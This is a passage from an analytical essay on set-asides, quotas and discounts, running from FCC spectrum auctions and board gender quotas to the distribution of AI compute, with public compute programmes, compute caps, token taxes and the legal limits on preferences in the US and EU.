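The United States has the longest record of reserving an expensive, productive asset. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has auctioned the right to use radio frequencies there since 1994. In one of its first auctions, for 30 regional paging licences, companies owned by women or minorities got a 40 percent discount on ten licences and could pay in instalments. In *Deficit Reduction Through Diversity* (1996), Ian Ayres and Peter Cramton valued the two benefits together at about half of the winning bid, but estimated that they increased government revenue by about $45 million, or 12 percent.

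A discount for a weaker bidder can raise revenue by making a stronger bidder pay more. Suppose a licence is worth 110 to a large company and 60 to a small one. Without a discount, the large company wins by bidding just over 60. With a 40 percent discount, the small company can bid up to 100, because it would pay only 60, so the large company has to bid just over 100. But if the licence is worth only 90 to the large company, the small one wins with a bid of 90 and pays 54, and the government earns less than it would without the discount. In this example, the government gains only when the small company, which the discount is meant to help, loses. Ayres and Cramton pointed out that revenue can also rise when favoured bidders take some of the licences, because the large companies then have to compete harder for the rest. Their estimate depends on what those companies would have bid otherwise,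 which nobody can observe.

Giving small firms a discount usually costs less than shutting large companies out. Susan Athey, Dominic Coey and Jonathan Levin (2013), in *Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions*, studied US national forest timber sales, some of which were open only to small firms. They estimated that these restricted sales lowered revenue and often left the timber with firms that could make less use of it, while a discount would have helped small firms at little cost.

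The FCC's largest set-aside, which reserved the "C block" of mobile phone licences for companies with annual revenue below $125 million and assets below $500 million, went badly wrong. The FCC had planned extra benefits for women and minorities, but a 1995 Supreme Court ruling made racial preferences much harder to defend, so it gave all small businesses the same 25 percent discount instead. The auction ended in 1996 with winning bids totalling $10.2 billion, or about $40 per person in the licensed areas. Large companies had paid about $15 per person for similar licences a year earlier.

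The payment terms encouraged such high bids. Winners paid 10 percent at the start and the rest over ten years. Suppose a company bids 100 for a licence that will be worth either 150 or 50, with equal chances. If the licence is worth 150, the company gains 50. If it is worth 50, the company stops paying and loses only its deposit of 10. On average it gains 20 despite bidding the full expected value, so it can afford to bid more.

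Prices for spectrum fell soon afterwards, and the largest winners went bankrupt. NextWave had bid $4.7 billion but had paid only about $500 million. The FCC took back NextWave's licences and sold them again, but in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law didn't allow the FCC to take them back. NextWave then sold most of the licences to two of the largest incumbent phone companies, Cingular for $1.4 billion and Verizon for $3 billion, so the set-aside ended up making money for NextWave's investors and creditors.

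One bankrupt winner, General Wireless, became a real competitor. After a court cut the price of its licences from about $1.06 billion to $166 million, the company, later called MetroPCS, built a network that served about 9 million customers before it merged with T-Mobile in 2013. This suggests that a newcomer could run a phone company if it paid a realistic price for its licences.

Large companies can also claim a discount through a small partner. In an auction that ended in 2015, two small companies asked for $3.3 billion in discounts, but the satellite television company Dish held 85 percent of each. The FCC refused because Dish effectively controlled them. A set-aside for a group needs a test of who controls the asset, since the named licence holder may have little control over it.

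### Did quotas bring in weaker people?

*Gender Quotas and the Crisis of the Mediocre Man* (Timothy Besley, Olle Folke, Torsten Persson and Johanna Rickne, 2017) found that a Swedish gender quota raised the competence of male politicians. This runs against a common objection to quotas, that they replace able people with less able ones. In 1993, Sweden's Social Democratic party decided to alternate men and women on its lists for local elections, which changed the lists a lot in some of the country's 290 municipalities and hardly at all in others. Politicians counted as competent if they earned more in their ordinary jobs than people of the same age, education and occupation. For each additional 10 percentage points by which the quota raised women's share, the share of men who were competent rose by about 3 points, and the women were no less competent than before.

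Besley and colleagues think that mediocre leaders prefer mediocre colleagues, who won't threaten their position. The quota forced them to drop some of the men, and the mediocre ones went first. This depends on having enough able women to replace them, which a party with thousands of members usually does.

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Norway's gender quota for company boards. Kenneth Ahern and Amy Dittmar's *The Changing of the Boards* (2012) followed 248 listed companies from 2001 to 2009. When a minister unexpectedly announced the quota plan in 2002, share prices fell by about 3.5 percent at companies with no women directors and hardly moved at the others. Later, a forced increase of 10 percentage points in women's share of a board was associated with a 12 percent fall in the company's market value relative to its assets. Ahern and Dittmar blamed the new directors' youth and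 lack of executive experience.

Espen Eckbo, Knut Nygaard and Karin Thorburn disputed this in *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited* (2022). Shares in one country tend to rise and fall together, so a few hundred companies on the same day provide much less evidence than a few hundred independent cases would. After allowing for this and for other problems with the data and timing, they found no effect reliably distinguishable from zero. Their criticism of the estimated size of the loss is persuasive, but it doesn't prove that there was no loss.

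A fall in profits doesn't necessarily mean the new boards were incompetent either. *A Female Style in Corporate Leadership?* (David Matsa and Amalia Miller, 2013) found that Norwegian companies under the quota laid off fewer workers than similar companies elsewhere, which raised their wage costs and reduced short-term profits. The new boards may have made a mistake, or they may have valued their workers more than earlier boards had. If they did value workers more, the quota changed how the companies used their money, as the village reservations did for councils in India.

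### Who ended up with the resources?

The best evidence that set-asides can build up a group's own businesses comes from American cities, many of which reserved part of their contracts for minority-owned firms in the 1980s. *The Impact of City Contracting Set-Asides on Black Self-Employment and Employment* (Chatterji, Chay and Fairlie, 2014) uses the programs' different start dates to compare cities before and after the programs began. The gap in business ownership between black and white men fell by about 3 percentage points, mainly in industries that did a lot of work for cities. Better-educated men got most of the benefit.

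Quotas for boards and committees changed their membership, and in Norway they raised the pay of the women who joined, but the studies found no gains for other women, and in France women probably lost jobs. The Indian reservations did more because they came with a budget. They moved public money towards women's priorities, and after ten years women were probably winning more of these posts without a quota. But a chief couldn't keep or invest the budget, so the women gained influence over resources without accumulating any.

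Grants, contracts and licences all give a resource directly to the recipient. A researcher or a small builder can use a grant or a contract straight away, because it pays for the work. A company with a phone licence still has to raise the money to build a network. If it can't, it can only sell the licence, and the buyers with the most money are usually the incumbents. A small AI developer with a reserved block of chips could be in the same position if it couldn't pay for the electricity and staff to use them.

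## What has inclusion achieved in AI, with and without access to compute and data?

AI companies, conferences and the United Nations have tried to include people the field had left out, mostly by giving them a seat, a job or a chance to comment. Separately, governments have begun to lend computing time to researchers and small companies. These measures should be judged by different results. A committee seat can change who takes part in a decision, so it makes little sense to call it a failure because OpenAI still has more chips than anyone else. A public computing centre should change what people outside the leading companies can build.

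### Seats on the UN's AI panel

In August 2025 the United Nations created a 40-member scientific panel to report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) asks for expertise and for "geographical and gender balance", but it sets no minimum number of women or of members from poorer countries. It does require that no more than two members share a nationality or an employer, that no member work for the UN, and that one of the two chairs come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

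The nationality limit requires the panel to draw on at least 20 countries and gives Americans at most 5 percent of the seats, although most of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates for the seats. The United States voted against the appointments in February 2026.

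The panel has no compute to give out. It summarises existing research and is not allowed to tell governments what to do. Its staff support must come from the UN's existing resources, and travel money for people from developing countries depends on voluntary donations. If well-equipped laboratories produce most of the research, a balanced panel will still mainly summarise their work, though its members may ask different questions about it. They might also help to put compute on the agenda, because the same resolution set up a yearly meeting of governments of up to two days, whose topics include skills and capacity in high-performance computing. Nobody has yet evaluated whether the panel's membership affects its conclusions.

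### Jobs and conferences

Some groups have been almost absent from AI research. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) reports that only five of the 2,695 institutional affiliations listed at five major language-technology conferences in 2018 were African. Organisations such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI run workshops, find mentors and pay for travel. But in 2018 Canada refused visas to dozens of researchers whom Black in AI had expected at its workshop in Montreal.

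Organisers of inclusion programmes usually report how many people attended or found a mentor. These counts can't separate a programme's effect from the growth of the whole field, and no published study seems to compare the people a programme accepted with similar people it turned away.

A few hiring programmes have included some compute. OpenAI began its Scholars programme in 2018 by giving eight people from underrepresented groups a three-month stipend, a mentor and $25,000 each in cloud credits. OpenAI later hired some of its scholars. This benefited them, but the credits were temporary, and the trained researchers joined a company that was already a leader. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with the applicants it rejected.

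### Asking people how a system should work

Participatory design means involving the people a system affects in designing it. *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022) objects that the word "participation" covers very different things. Much participation is work that improves AI systems, done by people who label photographs, edit Wikipedia or solve picture puzzles to prove they are human. They often do it without pay or without knowing that they are improving AI, and they have no say over what the systems do.

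Consultation gives people a little more influence, but it is usually a short project, after which the company decides what to do with the advice. Sloane and colleagues would prefer long partnerships with shared decisions, but they doubt that companies can manage this while they want to sell the same product everywhere. If consulting hospital patients in one city costs a company $50,000, doing the same in 200 cities would cost $10 million, and much of the appeal of software is that selling it in another city costs almost nothing.

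"Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" warns of "participation washing", where a company invites people to take part so that it can say it did. The paper's proposed remedies include asking for consent, paying participants, fitting each consultation to its setting, and keeping a public database of failures. These would make participation fairer, but a company could adopt all of them without giving up any of its chips.

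Practitioners have accepted much of this criticism without giving up on participation. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by people who worked at Google or its AI company DeepMind, repeats the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein's old warning that participation without redistributed power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". The paper still calls for more participation, because people who live with a system know things its designers don't. It adds that being included isn't the same as taking part, and that a company's consultation can't replace laws made by elected governments.

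Their best example is a Māori community in New Zealand that in 2018 recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in its own language in 10 days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. It then refused to give companies the recordings, because it wanted Māori people to build the tools and benefit from them. The community had much more bargaining power than someone invited to comment on a finished chatbot, because it held something the companies wanted and couldn't easily get elsewhere.

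Birhane and colleagues also argue that the benefits of participation, such as new skills and friendships, are gradual and hard to measure. That is fair, but it makes the case for participation very hard to test. A project could at least report who got paid, who owns the data and which decisions changed. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) lists limited evidence among the concerns researchers have raised about these projects.

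### Masakhane

Masakhane, an online research community for African languages, shows how much people can do with very little compute once they are included. It grew out of an African machine-learning school and reached more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries within about a year. Anyone could join, whatever their education. Someone who came because they wanted schoolbooks in their own language could learn to train a translation model.

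Masakhane set out to counter a form of cumulative advantage. Nekoto and colleagues describe a "virtuous cycle" for languages like English and French, in which plentiful text makes good translation software possible, and the software helps people produce more text. Languages with little text online never enter this cycle. In May 2020 Wikipedia had about 6.1 million articles in English and 1,487 in Igbo, which has 27 million speakers.

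Masakhane's members tried to start the cycle themselves by collecting translations, training models on them and publishing the results as benchmarks (scores for later researchers to beat). Birhane and colleagues count 46 benchmarks, covering translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English. Speakers of these languages checked about a third of the translation systems. By 2025 the community had shared 359 models and 25 datasets on the website Hugging Face, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025).

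These datasets and models are better evidence than a head count, since many of them didn't exist before. But they don't show how much difference Masakhane made to the people who speak the languages, because nobody has measured how many use them. In an early survey, 86.5 percent of respondents said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators, but people who were enjoying the project were probably more likely to answer.

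Google supplied the compute for Masakhane's tutorials through Colab, a service that lends people a chip through their web browser. The tutorials used models small enough to train on that chip. This was enough for useful translation research in 2020, but not for training a leading language model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reports that Masakhane has also relied on credits from Google, OpenAI and Oracle, which those companies can stop giving.

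Another difficulty is that companies with enough compute could benefit most from open work like Masakhane's, as Birhane and colleagues warn. If Masakhane publishes 10,000 translated sentences, a student in Lagos can use them to train a small model, and Google can use them to improve a product for millions of people. Speakers of the language may gain from both, but Google gets the revenue. The Māori approach avoids this by keeping the data closed, but it gets less help from outsiders.

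### Writing the test without running it

Kenya's AI Safety Institute had a similar experience in 2025, when it took part in an international test of AI agents. Kenyan researchers created new tasks involving fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. This was a larger role than in an earlier exercise, where Kenya had only annotated data. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the test, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models.

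*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* looked for this pattern in 12 African projects that evaluated AI systems or the methods for testing them. It examined who designed each evaluation and who controlled the compute, data, money and model access it required. Groups that controlled the design but not the resources never achieved more than partial independence.

This result partly follows from the definitions. The paper counts the ability to repeat and continue an evaluation as part of independence, so a group that relies on someone else's compute can hardly score well. The paper also had to rely on public documents. Usefully, though, it counts a grant that can't be withdrawn during the project as the evaluator's own resource, and cloud credits from a provider as only partly so. A group may therefore not need to own a data centre if it has secure money to rent from one.

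### Public computing programmes

Few African researchers have either. The same paper quotes a United Nations Development Programme estimate that only 5 percent of Africa's AI talent has enough compute. Researchers elsewhere have a milder form of the same problem, and universities began asking governments for help some years ago. CSIS's *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute* describes a Stanford University proposal to give academic and public-interest researchers free or cheap access to advanced machines. The US government started a pilot of its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, and other governments have built or rented larger systems.

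The table compares four of these programmes with the 1.74 million H100 equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The NAIRR figure is a 2024 estimate, and the others are for late 2025. The European figure is the combined capacity of four large supercomputers linked to the AI Factories programme, and the Indian one counts every chip as one H100, so both are rough.

| Programme | Approximate capacity (H100 equivalents) | Share of OpenAI's compute | Who can apply |
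|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, United States | 5,000 | 0.3% | US researchers and teachers, and some small firms with federal grants |
| AI Factories, European Union | 37,000 | 2.1% | Researchers, start-ups and other companies, with free time for smaller firms |
| IndiaAI Mission | 38,000 | 2.2% | Start-ups, small firms, researchers, students and public bodies |
| AI Research Resource, United Kingdom | 6,300 | 0.4% | UK researchers and small firms |

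The four programmes together had about 5 percent of the compute that OpenAI was using. AI researchers can get even less than this, because scientists also use the European machines for other work, such as climate models. The programmes set compute aside for types of user, mainly researchers and small companies, and none reserves a fixed share for women or for an ethnic minority.

The NAIRR pilot gives its average user very little compute. By the summer of 2025 it had supported more than 400 research teams. If 400 teams had shared its capacity equally, each would have had about 12 chips. That is enough to adapt an existing model or train a small one, which is a real improvement for many university groups, but not enough to repeat an experiment that a leading developer ran on 10,000 chips.

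India, by contrast, has concentrated some of its compute. The government pays up to 40 percent of the price, which brought the average cost below a dollar per chip-hour. It promised the start-up Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months to build a language model for India, and in February 2026 Sarvam presented one with 105 billion parameters. Sarvam therefore received roughly a tenth of the national total. This improved India's chance of producing a substantial model, but it may also have created an early leader among Indian start-ups.

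The EU wants several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and the UK promised in January 2025 to expand its public AI compute at least 20-fold by 2030. A 20-fold increase over five years is about 1.8-fold a year. If the world's AI compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would increase nearly 400-fold over the same period, and the UK programme's share of the total would fall by about 95 percent.

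In Africa, some shared computing facilities are in universities and others belong to companies. The University of Cape Town's computing centre trained a small model for South African languages, described in *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026). Cassava Technologies announced plans in 2025 for 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and up to 12,000 more in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. All 15,000 chips would provide about 0.9 percent as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Users would have to pay to use them unless a donor did.

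Chips alone wouldn't solve the problem. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) reports that a commercial directory lists about 256 data centres in Africa, compared with 540 in the United Kingdom. The African centres are concentrated in a few countries, and power cuts are a daily problem in much of West and Central Africa. A researcher in a city with unreliable power may get more from remote access to a machine abroad than from a promised local one, though the foreign provider then sets the terms.

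None of these programmes has a published evaluation of whether access caused better research, more successful companies or a more varied group of AI developers. They report outputs, such as the number of projects or the models that users trained. These outputs can mislead in the same way as repeat grants, because stronger teams are more likely to win computing time.

A programme that scores applications could properly test its effects without much difficulty, either by comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, as Bol and colleagues did with Dutch grants, or by holding a lottery among applications of similar quality. The study should track where the teams went next, because a programme might help people build careers without helping them obtain compute of their own.

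*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the American and European programmes have shown that large-scale public compute is possible, but that both are still far from letting their users govern it. A committee of experts may still allocate computing time better than a vote of users would. But groups that have rarely won computing time will also rarely have the experience that such committees look for.

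### Reserving part of private data centres

Since private companies own most of the chips, some people want them to share. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, suggests that the largest cloud companies should set aside "civic compute credits" for charities, local governments and schools whenever they build data centres. American cable companies similarly had to reserve channels for public use. Five percent of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis would be about 15,000 H100 equivalents, three times the NAIRR pilot's compute.

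The credits would be of little use to a small charity unless they came with staff and money. They would also raise the cost of building, so a company might charge its other customers more, build less, or move to a place without the rule. If charities left their hours unused while other customers were waiting, the rule would waste scarce chips. Letting charities sell spare hours would reduce the waste, but many might then sell all their hours, as NextWave sold its phone licences.

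The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* goes further, proposing that every data centre on public land be publicly owned and serve public research. This would avoid taking capacity from a private owner, but taxpayers would have to pay for the chips and for replacing them every few years.

Another approach is to leave ownership of the chips unchanged but regulate how the owners treat customers. Ramzanali (2026), in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI providers should have to treat similar customers alike, as telegraph and telephone companies had to. He gave the example of Windsurf, a programming start-up that depended on Anthropic's models. Anthropic cut back Windsurf's access after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the start-up. Such a rule could protect a start-up from this, but it wouldn't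 help anyone who can't afford the normal price.

### Limits on how much one company can hold

Mobile phone regulation offers a stronger precedent. In the United States, the FCC once limited how much spectrum a company could hold in one area, and PYMNTS reported that the head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division later supported new caps. The FCC instead reserved some of the frequencies in an auction that ended in 2017 for companies that held little spectrum of that type. T-Mobile, already a national company, won the most. The rule strengthened a challenger to the two leaders, but it wasn't meant to bring in an excluded group and didn't do so.

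A cap on compute could have a similar result. Suppose a government had limited each AI developer to 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would have had to give up about 1.5 million between them. Meta was just below the limit and SpaceXAI had room for almost 400,000 more, so rich rivals would have been the most likely buyers of those chips. Concentration among developers would have fallen, but a university in Nairobi would have gained nothing unless the rule reserved some of the chips for it.

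The analogy with spectrum also has a weakness. The amount of usable spectrum is nearly fixed, so limiting how much one company holds leaves more for others. But manufacturers make chips to meet demand, and they may make fewer if the largest customers are not allowed to buy more. Dividing chips among more companies can also make them less useful, because training the largest models requires a great many chips working together.

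Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a more flexible system based on markets for pollution permits. A company would receive allowances for the computation it uses to run its models, and could sell the ones it didn't need. Suppose the rules allow 90 units of computation for a certain amount of work. A company that does the work with 80 units can sell 10 allowances, while one that needs 120 has to buy 30. Bornstein and Bedi hope small companies and academics could earn money by running models efficiently and selling their spare allowances.

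Who benefits would depend on how the government hands out the allowances. If it bases them on past use, as pollution markets often do, the biggest companies get the most and newcomers have to buy all of theirs. Basing them on efficiency is fairer to newcomers, but large companies can afford to hire the best engineers and may be the most efficient, as Nvidia and Microsoft were at training in the study by Mertens and colleagues. Regulators would also have to decide how much computation a spelling correction and a mathematical proof should each need.

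The main objections to the scheme are slower growth, compliance costs and national security. A country that limited its own developers might fall behind one that didn't. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists redistribution of AI development within and between countries among the possible uses of compute policy, but also warns about the risks of governing compute at all. Spreading powerful chips among many more organisations would give thieves more targets and make dangerous uses harder to detect.

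A compute cap also wouldn't remove a leader's advantage in methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) studied caps intended for safety and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to dramatically slow the discovery of better training methods. That weakens the objection that caps would stop progress, but it also suggests that a leader under a cap could continue to find better methods and not share them.

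In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose sharing money rather than chips. Governments would tax AI use by the token in the customer's country. If people in a country spent $100 million a year on AI, a 10 percent tax would raise $10 million, enough to rent about 570 chips all year at $2 per chip per hour. But a flat rate per token would be unfair to speakers of many African languages, whose sentences often break into more tokens than English ones, so Irwin and colleagues want different rates. They also acknowledge that they haven't solved how to tax people who run a model on their own machines.

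None of these schemes has a track record in AI, so the evidence comes from other industries or from models. Governments also show little sign of adopting the more ambitious ones soon. California's 2025 AI safety law set up a group to plan CalCompute, one of the public compute reserves that Nagar and Eaves (2025) describe, but didn't pay for any chips.

### What the law allows

American law makes it very hard to reserve jobs or compute by race or sex. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. That case concerned students, but employment law had already restricted preferences in hiring. In 1979 the Court let an aluminium company reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers. It has never overruled that decision, but an AI company that copied the programme today could expect to be sued.

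Private grants are at legal risk too. The Fearless Fund, an investment firm in Atlanta, ran a contest that gave $20,000 to small businesses owned by Black women. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that the contest probably broke an 1866 law against racial discrimination in contracts, and the fund closed it. A cloud company that offered free compute only to Black founders would face much the same argument, at least in the states that court covers.

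The pressure increased in 2025. An executive order in January required federal contractors and grant recipients to certify that they run no illegal diversity programmes, and a false certification can lead to heavy penalties. In June the Supreme Court ruled in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that members of a majority group don't need extra evidence to bring a discrimination claim against their employer. The Justice Department then warned grant recipients that choosing people by place or background could also be illegal if the real purpose was to favour a race or sex.

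Governments can still reserve resources on other grounds, such as a company's size or a university's location. Congress has told the National Science Foundation to aim to spend a growing share of its money, reaching 20 percent in 2029, in states that have received little research funding in the past. A similar rule for NAIRR would directly counter the concentration of compute, but it would help women or Black researchers only if they worked in those states.

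European Union law leaves more room for preferences based on sex. Where women are underrepresented, a public employer may favour a woman over an equally qualified man, as long as it considers each man's case individually rather than giving women automatic priority. In 2000 the EU's highest court also accepted a German rule that reserved at least half of certain training places for women, partly because men could get the same training elsewhere. Reserving computing time for women in training might be allowed on the same reasoning, but no court has decided such a case.

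The EU also requires large listed companies to aim for at least 40 percent of each sex among their non-executive directors, or a third among all directors, by June 2026. This rule doesn't cover OpenAI or Anthropic, which aren't European listed companies. EU law allows, but doesn't require, measures to make up for disadvantages faced by ethnic minorities, and the rules vary by country. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* argues that the EU's charter of rights supports public research capacity, but doesn't claim that researchers have a right to unlimited compute.

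In 2019, Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands opened all its permanent academic jobs only to women for the first six months of recruitment, and gave each woman it hired €100,000 to start her research. The Dutch human rights institute ruled in 2020 that the policy went too far because it covered every post, regardless of how few women a department had. The university then adjusted the preference to each department. The ruling was about who could apply for the jobs, and the university could still offer research money with them.
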